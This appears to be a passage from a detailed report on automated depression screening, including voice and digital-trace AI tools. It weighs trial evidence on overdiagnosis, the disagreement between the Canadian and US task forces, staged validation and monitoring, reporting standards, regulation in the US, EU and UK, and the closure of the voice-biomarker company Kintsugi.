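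Natural improvement makes overtreatment hard to notice. *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening (DISCOVER)* (Kohlmann, Sikorski and colleagues, 2024) reports a German trial in which 4,878 people filled in the PHQ-9 online. The trial followed the 1,178 who scored 10 or more and had no recent diagnosis. A third received no result, a third a standard message and a third a message tailored to their answers. Those who received no result improved by an average of 3.4 points in six months.

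Some of that improvement was due to treatment, since a quarter of the group started psychotherapy or an antidepressant. Some was statistical, because people selected for a high score tend to score lower the next time. But a doctor who prescribes an antidepressant to someone like this will often see an improvement, credit the drug and become more confident in the diagnosis.

Accuracy studies do not resolve this problem. Moynihan, Henry and Moons (2014), in *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment*, note that researchers usually measure how well a test detects the presence of a disease, not how well it detects clinically meaningful stages. In such studies, Marek and a suicidal patient each count as one true positive. They also warn that a good average result in a treatment trial can hide many low-risk participants who gain nothing.

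### From the flag to the prescription

At a first visit, Ines's doctor can correct the app's mistake by asking about her working hours, but the visit still takes time from other patients. At 5% prevalence, a tool with 80% sensitivity and specificity wrongly flags 190 of every 1,000 people screened, and a 20-minute appointment for each would take about 63 hours. Agarwal and Lang note that the preventive and chronic care that guidelines recommend already takes more time than primary care clinicians have, and that a false positive can lead to further visits, referrals and prescriptions.

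An app that scores people every week can send Ines back to her doctor after her next run of night shifts. If each assessment by the doctor had a 5% chance of wrongly confirming depression, independent of the others, her chance of at least one wrong diagnosis after five visits would be about 23%. Her doctor may instead learn to ignore the flags, which is reasonable while she is well but could mean missing a depression if she later develops one.

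The doctor's assessment should catch a wrong flag, but doctors have only a few minutes and can give a high score too much weight. In *Improving the precision of depression diagnosis in general practice*, Brinck-Claussen, Curth and colleagues (2021) tested how a questionnaire affects doctors' diagnoses. They randomised 51 Danish practices into two groups. In one, GPs used the Major Depression Inventory, a self-report questionnaire, whenever they suspected depression and let the result guide the diagnosis. In the other, GPs worked as usual. Research assistants who did not know which method a GP had used then interviewed 500 patients the GPs had diagnosed, usually within a week.

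| | Usual assessment | Questionnaire every time |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a GP diagnosis of depression | 256 | 244 |
| Interview did not confirm depression | 19 (7%) | 41 (17%) |
| of whom had no psychiatric diagnosis at all | 7 | 15 |

The other 38 patients without confirmed depression had a different disorder, mostly an anxiety disorder. They needed help, but possibly not the help that a depression diagnosis leads to.

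The groups differed in more than whether GPs used the questionnaire, since GPs recorded a score for 84% of patients in the usual group and 89% in the other. The researchers suggest the timing of the questionnaire mattered. Danish guidelines tell GPs to use it only after a patient reports at least two of three core symptoms, which would reduce the number of people it could mislabel. The researchers could not check whether GPs in the usual group followed this advice.

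A GP could not have spotted these errors from the scores. Patients without depression on interview averaged 30 points, which is in the questionnaire's range for moderate depression, while those with confirmed mild depression averaged only 26.

Both error rates are shares of the patients whom GPs diagnosed, not of everyone they assessed. They may be too low, because GPs made the final decision when their diagnosis differed from the interview result. Only 51 of 713 invited practices took part, and the researchers could not estimate how many depressed patients each method missed, so the trial does not show that usual assessment is better overall. But it shows that routinely using a questionnaire can make diagnosis less precise, even among patients whom a doctor already suspects of being depressed. An app would also refer people whom no doctor suspected. Depression is rarer among them, so more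 of them could be wrongly diagnosed.

DISCOVER gives an idea of what happens to people who screen positive without having the disorder. Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, interviewed 820 participants, of whom 306 (37%) did not meet the criteria for the disorder. Over the next six months, 35 of them (11%) reported that a health professional had diagnosed them with depression or burnout, and 64 (21%) started psychotherapy or medication, with psychotherapy about twice as common.

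Some of these diagnoses and treatments may have been appropriate. Participants were asked about burnout as well as depression, some probably needed treatment for anxiety, and others could have become depressed after the interview. The figures are therefore closer to an upper estimate of the harm, at least in a country where health insurance covers psychotherapy.

A doctor who is unsure about Marek can arrange to see him again in two weeks without recording a diagnosis. If Marek has recovered by then, he has lost very little by waiting. If he is worse, the doctor has better grounds for a prescription.

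### Living with the label

Sikorski also reports interviews with 26 DISCOVER participants about being screened. Many said the questions made them notice symptoms they had denied or played down. Some accepted the idea that they were depressed and were relieved to have an explanation and to learn they were not alone or imagining things. Others rejected the idea, and some felt sad or blamed themselves for not taking their condition seriously. A few said the questions brought back distressing memories.

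These people had volunteered to answer questions about their well-being, and 86% of all participants in the trial thought they had or might have depression. Ines answered no such questions. She would learn from her phone that she might be depressed, and she would have no answers to look back at to see why, as someone who had just filled in the PHQ-9 would.

A diagnosis can also affect people outside the clinic. In many countries, life and disability insurers ask applicants about past psychiatric diagnoses and can charge more or refuse cover. Pilots may have to stop flying while a medical examiner reviews their case. But a diagnosis can justify sick leave or entitle someone to treatment, so it could help or harm their working life. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care found no screening trial that measured labelling, stigma or time lost from work.

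Awareness campaigns and screening may also increase the number of people who report mental health problems. According to the prevalence inflation hypothesis, people who hear a lot about mental illness start to interpret ordinary distress as a symptom. Some then avoid things they find difficult or watch their moods closely, and feel worse as a result. But campaigns also help people recognise real illness, so a rise in reported cases does not show which effect is larger.

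DISCOVER is a weak test of whether a label makes people worse. After one month, PHQ-9 scores had clearly worsened in 5.7% of those who received the standard message, 2.0% of those who received the tailored one and 2.9% of those who received none. After six months, the group without feedback had the highest rate, at 6.8%. None of the differences was statistically significant. But one message to people who already suspected they had depression is much less exposure than years of campaigns or an app that sends a warning every few weeks.

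### Trials of telling people or their doctors the result

The main results of DISCOVER were disappointing for supporters of online screening.

| | No feedback | Standard message | Tailored message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in PHQ-9 score after six months | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Sought professional help | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| New diagnosis of depression | 13% | 16% | 17% |
| Started psychotherapy or an antidepressant | 25% | 29% | 28% |
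| Diagnosis without meeting the criteria at the start | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| More frequent suicidal thoughts after one month | 6% | 12% | 8% |

Only the difference in suicidal thoughts between the standard message and no feedback was statistically significant. The evidence is too weak to support Sikorski and colleagues' conclusion that their results refute the criticism that online screening leads to misdiagnosis and unnecessary treatment. The confidence interval for misdiagnosis after the standard message runs from 41% fewer cases than without feedback to almost three times as many. The messages also led few extra people to see a doctor, so they had little chance to cause extra diagnoses. A tool that alerts the doctor directly would be more likely to cause them.

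The result for suicidal thoughts may be due to chance. The researchers made 16 comparisons between feedback and no feedback. If there were no real effects and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 15% chance of at least one result as strong as this one (P = .01). The difference had also mostly disappeared after six months. But the difference was 37 people against 20, and the possible harm is serious enough that a developer should test for it before sending automated results. People in every group who reported frequent suicidal thoughts saw advice to seek help urgently, and a tool without such advice might do worse.

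A related trial, GET.FEEDBACK.GP, also informed doctors. *Cost-effectiveness of targeted feedback interventions after depression screening in primary care* (Kreis, König and colleagues, 2026) analysed 987 patients who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 in the waiting rooms of 64 German practices. In one group the GP received the result in a sealed envelope before the appointment, in another both the GP and the patient did, and in a third neither did. This is close to what Kintsugi proposed, although the signal came from a questionnaire, not the patient's voice.

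Depression was no less severe in the groups that received feedback. Neither costs, including pay lost to sick leave, nor a combined measure of length and quality of life differed significantly. Kreis and colleagues put the probability that feedback was cost-effective below 50%. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, it looked like better value for patients whose depression an interview confirmed a month later. Sikorski reports one benefit from the same trial. Doctors were more likely to offer psychotherapy when both they and the patient received the result.

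Everyone in DISCOVER and GET.FEEDBACK.GP filled in a questionnaire. If the questions alone prompt people to seek help, as the interviews suggest, the groups without feedback had already received part of the intervention, and the trials would underestimate the effect of screening compared with no screening. Passive tools have no questionnaire, so their developers cannot count on this benefit. The trial results apply to an app that uses digital traces only if its flag has a similar effect on people and doctors to questionnaire feedback.

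### Why two task forces disagree

In 2025, the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care made a strong recommendation against screening all adults, including those at elevated risk, with a questionnaire and cut-off, although it rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. This was partly because Canadians already struggle to get mental health care, and the task force recommends against services that will certainly use substantial resources without a demonstrated benefit.

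The US Preventive Services Task Force, by contrast, recommends screening all adults for depression. Its *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) gives this screening a grade of B, and *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2026), a clinical summary published in March, repeats that grade. The task force's grades determine which preventive services most US insurers must cover without charging the patient.

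Its membership has since changed, as Reuters reported in September in *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health committee* (2026). According to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), the panel met in November to consider recommendations for the first time since March 2025. The three drafts it discussed on the first day included one on perinatal depression but not the recommendation on screening adults in general.

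In July 2026, the journal American Family Physician published editorials for and against depression screening. In *Yes: It Improves Clinical Outcomes*, Stevermer and Cronk attribute most of the disagreement between the Canadian and US panels to the trials each one counted. The Canadian panel used three, with 3,804 participants. The US panel used 17, with 18,437, and found that the odds of being depressed afterwards were 40% lower in the intervention groups. Only one trial, of postpartum women in Hong Kong, appears in both reviews. The US panel excluded the Canadian panel's other two trials, in people with osteoarthritis and coronary disease, because their participants were not typical of primary care.

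Only four of the 17 US trials had an unscreened control group. In the other 13, everyone completed a questionnaire, but only the intervention group's clinicians received the results, sometimes with extra support for managing depression. Stevermer and Cronk regard this as a minor broadening of the question. Agarwal and Lang reply in the opposing editorial that when screening comes with better care, nobody can tell which of the two helped.

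*There are no randomized controlled trials that support…* (Thombs, Ziegelstein and colleagues, 2014) re-examined the trials behind an earlier US recommendation and set three conditions for a fair test of screening. Researchers must randomise people before screening them, exclude those already diagnosed or in treatment, and offer the same treatment to depressed patients in both groups.

These conditions are sensible for working out what a flag adds. They are less useful to a health service that plans to introduce screening together with new staff and follow-up, because it wants to know whether the whole package works. The US evidence suggests that such a package can work, but it does not support an app that only adds flags to an existing service. The two German trials, which added information but little care, found no improvement in depression.

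Each editorial has an author with a stake in one of the recommendations. Stevermer was a member of the US task force when he wrote his, and Lang was first author on the Canadian guideline, *Recommendation on screening adults for depression using a screening tool* (2025).

### How much over-diagnosis there might be

None of the three trials in the Canadian review measured over-diagnosis, so the panel inferred the risk of it from the accuracy of the PHQ-9. One trial found little or no difference in harms that antidepressants might have caused, and another reported no adverse events.

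Accuracy is only a starting point for estimating over-diagnosis. Suppose a service screens 1,000 adults, 110 of whom are depressed, and doctors confirm every true positive but, as in DISCOVER, wrongly diagnose 11% of the false positives. The table compares the PHQ-9 with a hypothetical perfect detector.

| Per 1,000 adults | PHQ-9 | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 90 | 110 |
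| Misdiagnoses | 14 | 0 |
| Over-diagnoses if 10% of correct diagnoses bring no net benefit | 9 | 11 |
| Over-diagnoses if 50% of correct diagnoses bring no net benefit | 45 | 55 |

A perfect detector would eliminate misdiagnosis but slightly increase over-diagnosis, because it would find more people like Marek. The share of diagnoses that bring no benefit matters more than the detector's accuracy, but no trial has measured that share.

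The review of attention-deficit disorder uses five questions that can help narrow the range: whether there is room for more diagnosis, whether diagnosis has increased, whether the extra cases are mild, whether some of them are treated, and whether the harms might outweigh the benefits. For online depression screening, there is plenty of room for more diagnosis, and some people who do not meet the criteria are treated. DISCOVER found no clear increase in diagnoses, and it is still unclear whether the harms outweigh the benefits.

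Carter (2017) argues in *Overdiagnosis* that diagnosis rates alone cannot show whether over-diagnosis is happening, because rates would also rise if doctors were finding people who had needed help for years. A rise in diagnoses after a service adopted an app would therefore not be enough to show that the app caused over-diagnosis. Researchers would have to compare how people, including those with mild episodes, fared with and without screening.

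### Missed depression and unequal access

For many people with depression, the greater danger is going unrecognised. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update on Clinical Guidelines* states that primary care fails to recognise or misidentifies up to 60% of people with major depression, and that rates are higher in low- and middle-income countries. Sikorski cites a German study in which doctors had diagnosed half of the primary care patients who met the criteria, and only 40% received treatment in line with guidelines.

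Untreated depression is more likely to become chronic and resistant to treatment, and depression raises the risk of suicide and physical illness. A patient whose depression is missed can therefore be harmed much more than Ines is by an unnecessary appointment. A developer who counts only false positives or only missed cases would overlook the harm caused by the other error.

GPs miss about half of their depressed patients and also diagnose depression in many people who do not have it. The same doctor can wrongly diagnose depression in a tired nurse and miss it in a patient who mentions only back pain. Telling doctors to diagnose less would not help the patient with back pain.

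Instead of screening, the Canadian task force recommends good clinical care, in which doctors ask patients how they are and stay alert to signs of depression. This depends on having a doctor who knows the patient. One physician who rated the guideline for a McMaster University evidence service commented that patients often don't share their thoughts without a very good relationship, and that seeing the same provider over time is becoming less common. The recommendation does little for people who see a different doctor at each visit or no doctor.

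Online tools can reach some of these people. About a million people a year use the charity Mental Health America's screening tool, and Sikorski cites research that found online screening particularly prominent in underserved rural communities. But online tools may not reach all groups equally. In DISCOVER, about half the participants had the highest level of schooling and only 11% had a migration background. A digital-trace tool could add to this inequality if it works less well for some groups, as the Facebook model did for Black users, because it would miss more depressed people in those groups and might reassure their doctors.

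Reaching people also does not ensure that they get good care. In a World Health Organization survey of 15 countries, fewer than half of adults with major depression had any contact with a health care specialist, and about 10% received evidence-based care. Roughly four out of five people who made contact therefore did not get adequate treatment, and a lack of screening was not what stopped them. Where there is no therapist nearby, a tool that finds more depressed people would lengthen the queue, and those least able to pay for private care would wait longest.

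## Safeguards before use in health care

A health service can prevent much of this harm by deciding, before it uses a depression tool, what evidence would justify using the tool and what will happen to each person the tool flags. Device regulators examine part of the evidence, but they do not usually check whether a clinic has staff available to talk to the people flagged.

### A sequence of evidence with stopping rules

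Each stage of testing costs more than the last and usually affects more patients. A developer who has spent years on a tool will be tempted to explain away a poor result, so the team should write down in advance which results would end the work or send it back to the previous stage.

| Stage | What the researchers do | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Interview study | Compare the tool with semistructured interviews in the kind of people it will screen | Its net benefit is no better than that of the PHQ-9 or of screening nobody |
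| Locked version | Freeze the model, the cut-off and the rules for missing data before the final test | Anyone changes the tool after seeing the results |
| External validation | Test the frozen tool at new sites, and separately by sex, age, ethnicity and language | Accuracy in any group falls below the agreed minimum |
| Silent running | Score real patients without showing anyone the result | The clinic could not follow up all the flags, or already knows about most of the people flagged |
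| Randomised trial | Compare patients' health with and without the tool | Patients are no better off, or some are worse off |
| Monitoring | Track flags and re-interview a sample for as long as the tool is in use | Results leave the agreed range |

Kintsugi's voice tool illustrates the first stage. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) recruited 14,898 adults through social media, gave them the PHQ-9 and recorded their answers to the question "How was your day?" Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and owned shares in it. Among 4,456 people kept out of training, the tool produced a result for about 80% and recommended further evaluation for the rest. Among those with a result, it flagged 71% of the people who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 and gave a negative result for 74% of those who scored lower.

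In that study, 69% of the flags were correct, but about 45% of the participants had a high questionnaire score. If 22% did, as in the Canadian task force's example, only 43% of the flags would be correct. Even the correct flags would only match the result of a questionnaire, not of an interview.

An interview study also needs participants who resemble the people the tool will screen. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, a copy of the company's trial registration, describes a plan to compare the tool with the SCID-5 interview in up to 1,000 English-speaking adults. Participants had to report some disruption to daily life, such as missed appointments or poor concentration. The trial excluded heavy smokers and people with a history of stroke or a voice disorder that affected their speech. A telehealth service's callers would include smokers and many people without such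 disruption, so the tool's accuracy in the trial might not hold there.

The second stage is to lock the tool, including its cut-offs. Kintsugi's 2025 study used cut-offs of 0.4449 and 0.5631 and gave no result for scores between them. Researchers can always find cut-offs that suit the data they already have, so only a test on new people shows how well they work. Tools that prompt a commercial language model are harder to lock because the supplier may replace the model. Since trivial changes to the prompt had large effects in Lin's study, a service should treat a new model version as a new screening tool.

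The FDA allows a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications and how the manufacturer will test them, and assesses their risks. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan to retrain a voice model on more recordings from men could qualify, provided the company set the test and the pass mark beforehand.

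Kintsugi's results by sex illustrate why external validation should include separate results for each group.

| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity + specificity − 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 74.0% | 68.9% | 42.9 |
| Men | 59.3% | 83.9% | 43.2 |
| Under 60 | 71.9% | 71.8% | 43.7 |
| 60 and over | 63.4% | 86.8% | 50.2 |

The tool missed about 41% of the men with high questionnaire scores, compared with 26% of the women. Mazur and colleagues suggest that it needs better training on men and may associate a more masculine voice with a lower likelihood of depression. But the values in the last column are almost the same for both sexes, so the tool seems to separate high scorers from low scorers about equally well in each. The gap could come mainly from using one cut-off for everybody. A lower cut-off for men might narrow the gap but falsely flag more of them, and the researchers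 would have to test it on new people.

During silent running, the software scores real patients but nobody in the clinic sees the results. The team can then count flags, failed recordings and patients whose depression the clinic already knew about. If a service with 500 callers a week used Kintsugi's tool and 22% of callers would score 10 or more, the tool would flag or return no result for about 245 people a week, all of whom would need a follow-up. A clinic that could follow up only 60 would learn about the shortfall before any results had alarmed patients. Researchers should tell participants that nobody is watching the results, since a caller might otherwise assume that someone would notice a crisis.

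A randomised trial should then test whether the flags help patients. In the German trials of screening feedback, the questionnaire itself may have prompted some people to seek help. Tools that work in the background could avoid this effect because they can score a patient's voice, for example, without a questionnaire. Researchers could therefore score everybody who consents and choose at random which clinicians receive the flags. Patients in the comparison group would receive ordinary care, with an agreed exception for immediate danger.

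Such a trial would need many people because most flags are wrong. Suppose that a quarter of flagged patients are depressed, and that telling clinicians about the flags lowers the depressed patients' PHQ-9 scores by 3 points and has no effect on the others. The average difference among flagged patients is then 0.75 points. By a standard rule of thumb, each group needs 16 × variance / difference² people. With a standard deviation of 6 points, that is 16 × 36 / 0.5625, or 1,024 people.

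The trial should also measure more than questionnaire scores. In November 2025, advisers to the FDA discussed a related product, a chatbot that treats depression. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that they wanted trials to measure daily functioning, patients' own reports and the share of safety problems that the software missed. A screening trial should also count new diagnoses in people who do not meet the criteria for depression.

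Monitoring has to continue after launch because phones, software and patients change. A new call-compression program, for example, could suddenly alter every recording. If a tool normally flags 29% of 1,000 patients a month, chance alone would rarely move the figure outside 25% to 33%, so a result beyond that range should prompt an investigation. A steady figure is less informative, because the tool can flag the same number of patients while picking the wrong ones, so the service should also regularly interview a random sample of flagged and cleared patients.

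Speakers at the FDA meeting disagreed about who should do this work and when. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, who develops a therapy chatbot, wanted developers to test their own systems and the FDA to audit the process. Miguel Amador of the company Complear wanted independent bodies involved too. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that manufacturers should have to address drift before approval, because the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. The developer of a depression tool should at least have to submit the monitoring plan, including its budget for interviews, before launch.

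### What the reporting standards require

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) is one of several standards for what researchers should publish about studies of this kind. It covers studies that compare an AI test with a reference standard, and requires researchers to describe the tool's intended use and place in the clinical workflow, the data, the evaluation method, and possible bias between groups. A paper on a voice test would therefore need to explain whether the test replaces the PHQ-9 or is used to decide who receives it.

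The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting how prediction models were developed and tested, whether they use logistic regression or machine learning. It replaced a checklist from 2015. Authors have to report how they chose participants, defined the outcome, handled missing data and examined fairness, as well as the model's calibration.

PROBAST+AI (2025) helps reviewers of prediction studies judge how far problems with the participants and data, predictors, outcome or analysis could have distorted the results. A reviewer could use it to mark down a study that used forum membership as its outcome, or one whose predictors included an interviewer's follow-up questions about therapy. Reviewers also judge whether the study's participants and setting match the intended use.

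DECIDE-AI (2022) is a reporting guideline for the first small studies in which clinicians act on an AI system's output. Researchers have to report who used the system, what training they had, how often they followed or overruled it, what errors occurred and whether anyone changed the system during the study. For a depression tool, these details would show whether doctors ask a flagged patient open questions or simply record the diagnosis. If the tool goes on to a randomised trial, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out the additional items to report.

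A team can meet every reporting requirement and still have a poor tool. Mazur and colleagues published accuracy by subgroup and accounted for everyone they excluded, so readers can see that accuracy differed between men and women. But their outcome was a self-report questionnaire rather than a clinical diagnosis.

### A pathway from consent to diagnosis

Before the tool collects anything, Ines needs to know what the app will record (what she types, where she goes and how she sleeps), who will see the score, how long the service will keep it and what will happen if the tool flags her. She should be able to refuse without losing any other care. Grace Chang, Kintsugi's founder, presented it as an advantage that patients would not notice her tool. A clinic could run such a tool in the background during a call, but it should ask for the patient's consent first.

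Jay Gupta of the FDA raised the same issue at the November meeting, noting that users may not think of typing rhythm, vocal analysis or facial expressions as medical information (*Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* transcript, 2025). The agency therefore considers whether patients know what data a device uses and how it works.

A flag should lead to a conversation and a second test, and only then to a diagnostic assessment. A nurse might tell Ines that the app has noticed changes in her sleep and movement, and ask how things have been. She would probably soon mention her night shifts. If the nurse still had concerns, Ines would fill in the PHQ-9, and a clinician would interview her if she scored 10 or more. The clinician would rule out other explanations before recording a diagnosis.

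The example below uses 1,000 patients, 100 of them depressed, and the accuracy of Kintsugi's tool in the 2025 study. Anyone without a verdict goes on to the next step, as the tool recommends. The example assumes that the PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of 85% and that the final interview is always right. It leaves out the nurse's conversation because nobody has measured its accuracy.

| | Voice test, then interview | Voice test, PHQ-9, interview (independent errors) | Voice test, PHQ-9, interview (voice test tracks PHQ-9 result) | PHQ-9 for everyone, then interview |
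|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9s completed | 0 | 448 | 491 | 1,000 |
| Interviews | 448 | 121 | 169 | 220 |
| Depressed people found | 77 | 65 | 65 | 85 |
| Interviews that find depression | 17% | 54% | 38% | 39% |
| Depressed people missed | 23 | 35 | 35 | 15 |

The first two columns rest on the generous assumption that the tool's published accuracy is its accuracy against interviews. In the one-step version, clinicians interview 448 people and find depression in about one in six. The two-step version cuts the interviews to 121 but misses 12 more depressed people. This reduction assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, meaning that a healthy person wrongly flagged by the voice test is no more likely than any other healthy person to score at least 10 on the PHQ-9.

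The assumption is doubtful for this tool because Kintsugi trained it to predict PHQ-9 results. In the third column, the voice test tracks only the questionnaire result and adds no other information about depression. Clinicians then conduct 169 interviews and find depression in essentially the same share of them as if everyone had filled in the PHQ-9. The voice test has kept about 23% of the people who would have screened positive from reaching an interview, whether or not they have depression. Its only other effect is that 509 patients don't have to fill in a nine-question form.

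To find out which column is more accurate, researchers would have to give the same people the voice test, the PHQ-9 and an interview. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Study* describes an earlier study that included questionnaires and interviews. That is the right design, but the sample of 132 people was small.

Services need a separate process for urgent risk, because a depression score does not measure suicidal intent and should not determine how quickly someone responds. If the second test is the PHQ-9, a patient may answer its question about suicidal thoughts on a phone at night. The service should show crisis contacts immediately and make sure that a trained person checks such answers within a set time. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), advisers discussing the therapy chatbot suggested a plan agreed in advance with a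 clinician and a single-tap button for reaching help.

The service also has to screen only as many people as its staff can handle. If an interview takes 45 minutes, the 121 interviews in the second column need about 91 hours. A clinic with 15 free hours a week should screen about 165 patients a week and pause when the queue grows. Chase Chick, whose company Gray Sky AI sells an app with counsellors on call, told the FDA's advisers that rules should require enough licensed staff for the number of users. Without such a rule, a company could claim human oversight while one counsellor covered thousands of people.

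After the interview, someone should add to Ines's record that a clinician assessed her and found no depression, so that the next doctor does not find an unexplained flag. The service should delete the raw messages and locations once they have served their purpose, and let her see, challenge and remove the score where the law allows. In the EU and UK, data protection law gives her the right to see and correct her data, and a more limited right to have it deleted. In the US, the federal health privacy law HIPAA covers doctors and insurers but not most apps that people download for themselves.

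### When software becomes a medical device

The developer's intended use for the software largely determines whether a regulator sees any of this evidence. Under US law, a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is a device, but software intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle, with no relation to disease, is not. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that the agency also chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers a daily coping exercise to people with a psychiatric diagnosis.

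An app that tells a user her sleep was less regular this week and suggests a fixed bedtime is probably a wellness product. If the same app used the same data to tell her that she showed signs of depression, it would be a medical device. A disclaimer does not necessarily change this, because the FDA can also infer intended use from a product's design and distribution.

Wellness apps and medical devices are hard to separate in practice. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told the FDA's advisers that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis, so the two categories overlap. Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) describes companies that avoid review by using a wellness label, a disclaimer or an exemption for software that supports clinicians' decisions. Innolitics sells regulatory advice and so has an interest in the subject,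 but the FDA also acknowledges that users confuse wellness apps with medical devices. In January 2026 the agency revised its wellness guidance to give makers of wearables more freedom to report measurements such as blood pressure, provided they make no diagnostic claim.

Devices that need FDA review usually take one of three routes. High-risk devices go through premarket approval, where the manufacturer must independently show that the device is safe and effective. Lower-risk devices can use the 510(k) route if they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no such product exists, the manufacturer can apply through the De Novo route, which creates a new category and may attach special requirements. Kintsugi chose De Novo because no authorised voice test for depression existed. If the FDA had authorised Kintsugi's test, later voice tests could have used the easier 510(k)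 route, with that test as the comparison.

The FDA has shown limited willingness to remove the 510(k) step. In 2026 the agency rejected a petition to partially exempt certain radiology software, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed devices that use generative AI for mental health. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none of this kind. The closest authorised diagnostic products were aids for assessing autism and attention-deficit disorder, which clinicians prescribe and interpret. The committee's advice does not bind the FDA. The committee did not consider a passive screening tool, although one of its scenarios was similar.

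The scenario was an over-the-counter product that would diagnose and treat depression in people who had never seen a clinician about it. The committee considered this much riskier than a prescribed therapy for patients with an existing diagnosis. Members said that AI systems could not reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity or detect suicide risk, all of which diagnosis requires. Models have improved considerably since then, but a developer would still have to meet the committee's conditions, which include close agreement with clinicians, extensive randomised trials and a way for the system to stop or pass the case to a person when it is uncertain.

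The committee wanted even stronger evidence for anyone aged 21 or under, including large trials involving child mental health specialists. It was very uncomfortable with any product that young people could use without a clinician. An app like the one the Columbia researchers are developing would raise these concerns if it told teenagers they were depressed. If it only nudged them towards more positive thoughts, the company might argue it was a wellness product.

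In the EU, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions generally falls into class IIa or higher under the Medical Device Regulation, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The AI Act treats such devices as high-risk and adds duties on data quality, risk management and human oversight. Those duties were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. In December 2025 it also proposed less demanding classification rules for medical software.

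In February 2025, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published guidance on when a digital mental health tool counts as a medical device. This depends on whether the tool has a medical purpose and does more than simple functions such as storing information. Great Britain's rules derive from older EU law and still place much software in the lowest class, where manufacturers assess their own products. The agency plans to move more software into higher classes. Until it does, a British clinic cannot assume that anyone outside the company has checked a tool's accuracy.

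### How Kintsugi ran out of time

Kintsugi tried to follow the regulated route. Its slides, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, list four one-hour meetings with the FDA between 2022 and 2025 to prepare its application. The meetings covered the reference standard, the trial design and the minimum acceptable accuracy. By February 2026 the company was closing down and giving its work away. In *Kintsugi’s Next Chapter*, Chang put its total spending at $30 million.

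Accounts differ on how far the application got. The slides for the November 2025 meeting describe the voice test as "validated" in a pivotal study that was part of an FDA submission, but the FDA's minutes call the submission "upcoming". The trial registration still listed the pivotal study as enrolling in early 2026, although companies do not always update these records promptly. Chang wrote that Kintsugi had "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which a reader could wrongly take to mean that the tool had been cleared.

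Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (The Verge), reports that Kintsugi ran out of money while waiting for its final submission, and that federal government shutdowns had slowed the process. Innolitics states that Kintsugi never filed. None of these accounts mentions a refusal, and the company most likely closed before it had a complete application for the FDA to judge. Without a published pivotal result, the claim that the test was validated against the SCID-5 remains unproven.

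Chang complained to the FDA's advisers that each cycle of questions and answers could take a hundred days or more, and that the path from prototype to live use had taken seven years. She also told Hart that the company had spent a lot of time teaching the regulator about AI. Hart adds that a process designed for products such as hip implants can force a company to freeze a model it would otherwise keep improving.

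Her more technical objection was that the SCID-5 is a shaky standard. She gave its kappa as 0.28 and said that even a perfect model would therefore reach only about 75% sensitivity and specificity. The arithmetic is right if half the participants are depressed. If each of two interviewers is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, then:

kappa = (2*a* − 1)², so *a* = (1 + √kappa) / 2

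With a kappa of 0.28, a perfect detector would agree with any one interviewer only 76% of the time. Kintsugi's slides suggest, but do not state, that the FDA wanted the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 75%. A perfect tool tested on 500 depressed participants would fail that requirement, because its interval for sensitivity would run from about 72% to 80%.

But the 0.28 comes from the DSM-5 field trials, which tested unscripted interviews, and clinicians should agree more often when they use the SCID-5. With a kappa of 0.7, a perfect detector would match one interviewer 92% of the time, so a detector could score well above 75%. Chang's objection depends on the 0.28, but she did not give a source for it. A company that doubted its reference standard could also have two clinicians interview each participant and settle their disagreements, which would make the standard more reliable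 but cost more.

Chang also argued that waiting had a downside. She said that clinicians screen for depression at fewer than 4% of US primary care visits, and that a tool that gave a result at 65% of visits and sent the other 35% to a paper questionnaire would increase usable screening 15-fold. That figure doesn't measure how many patients would benefit. At 75% sensitivity and specificity, and with 10% of patients depressed, 1,000 visits would produce 650 results and about 195 flags, of which 49 would be correct. Another 350 patients would need a questionnaire, compared with about 40 who complete one now. The clinic would have far more follow-up work, and trials have not shown that extra screening without extra care improves depression.

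Kintsugi's other evidence of benefit came from a behavioural health company that used the tool in a few hundred visits. Chang reported that about half as many patients dropped out, and according to the slides, the return on investment was 19-fold. She did not describe a comparison group. She said the tool also helped the company tell new patients how many visits each therapist's patients typically needed before they felt better. That information could have encouraged people to stay even if the tool did not detect depression accurately.

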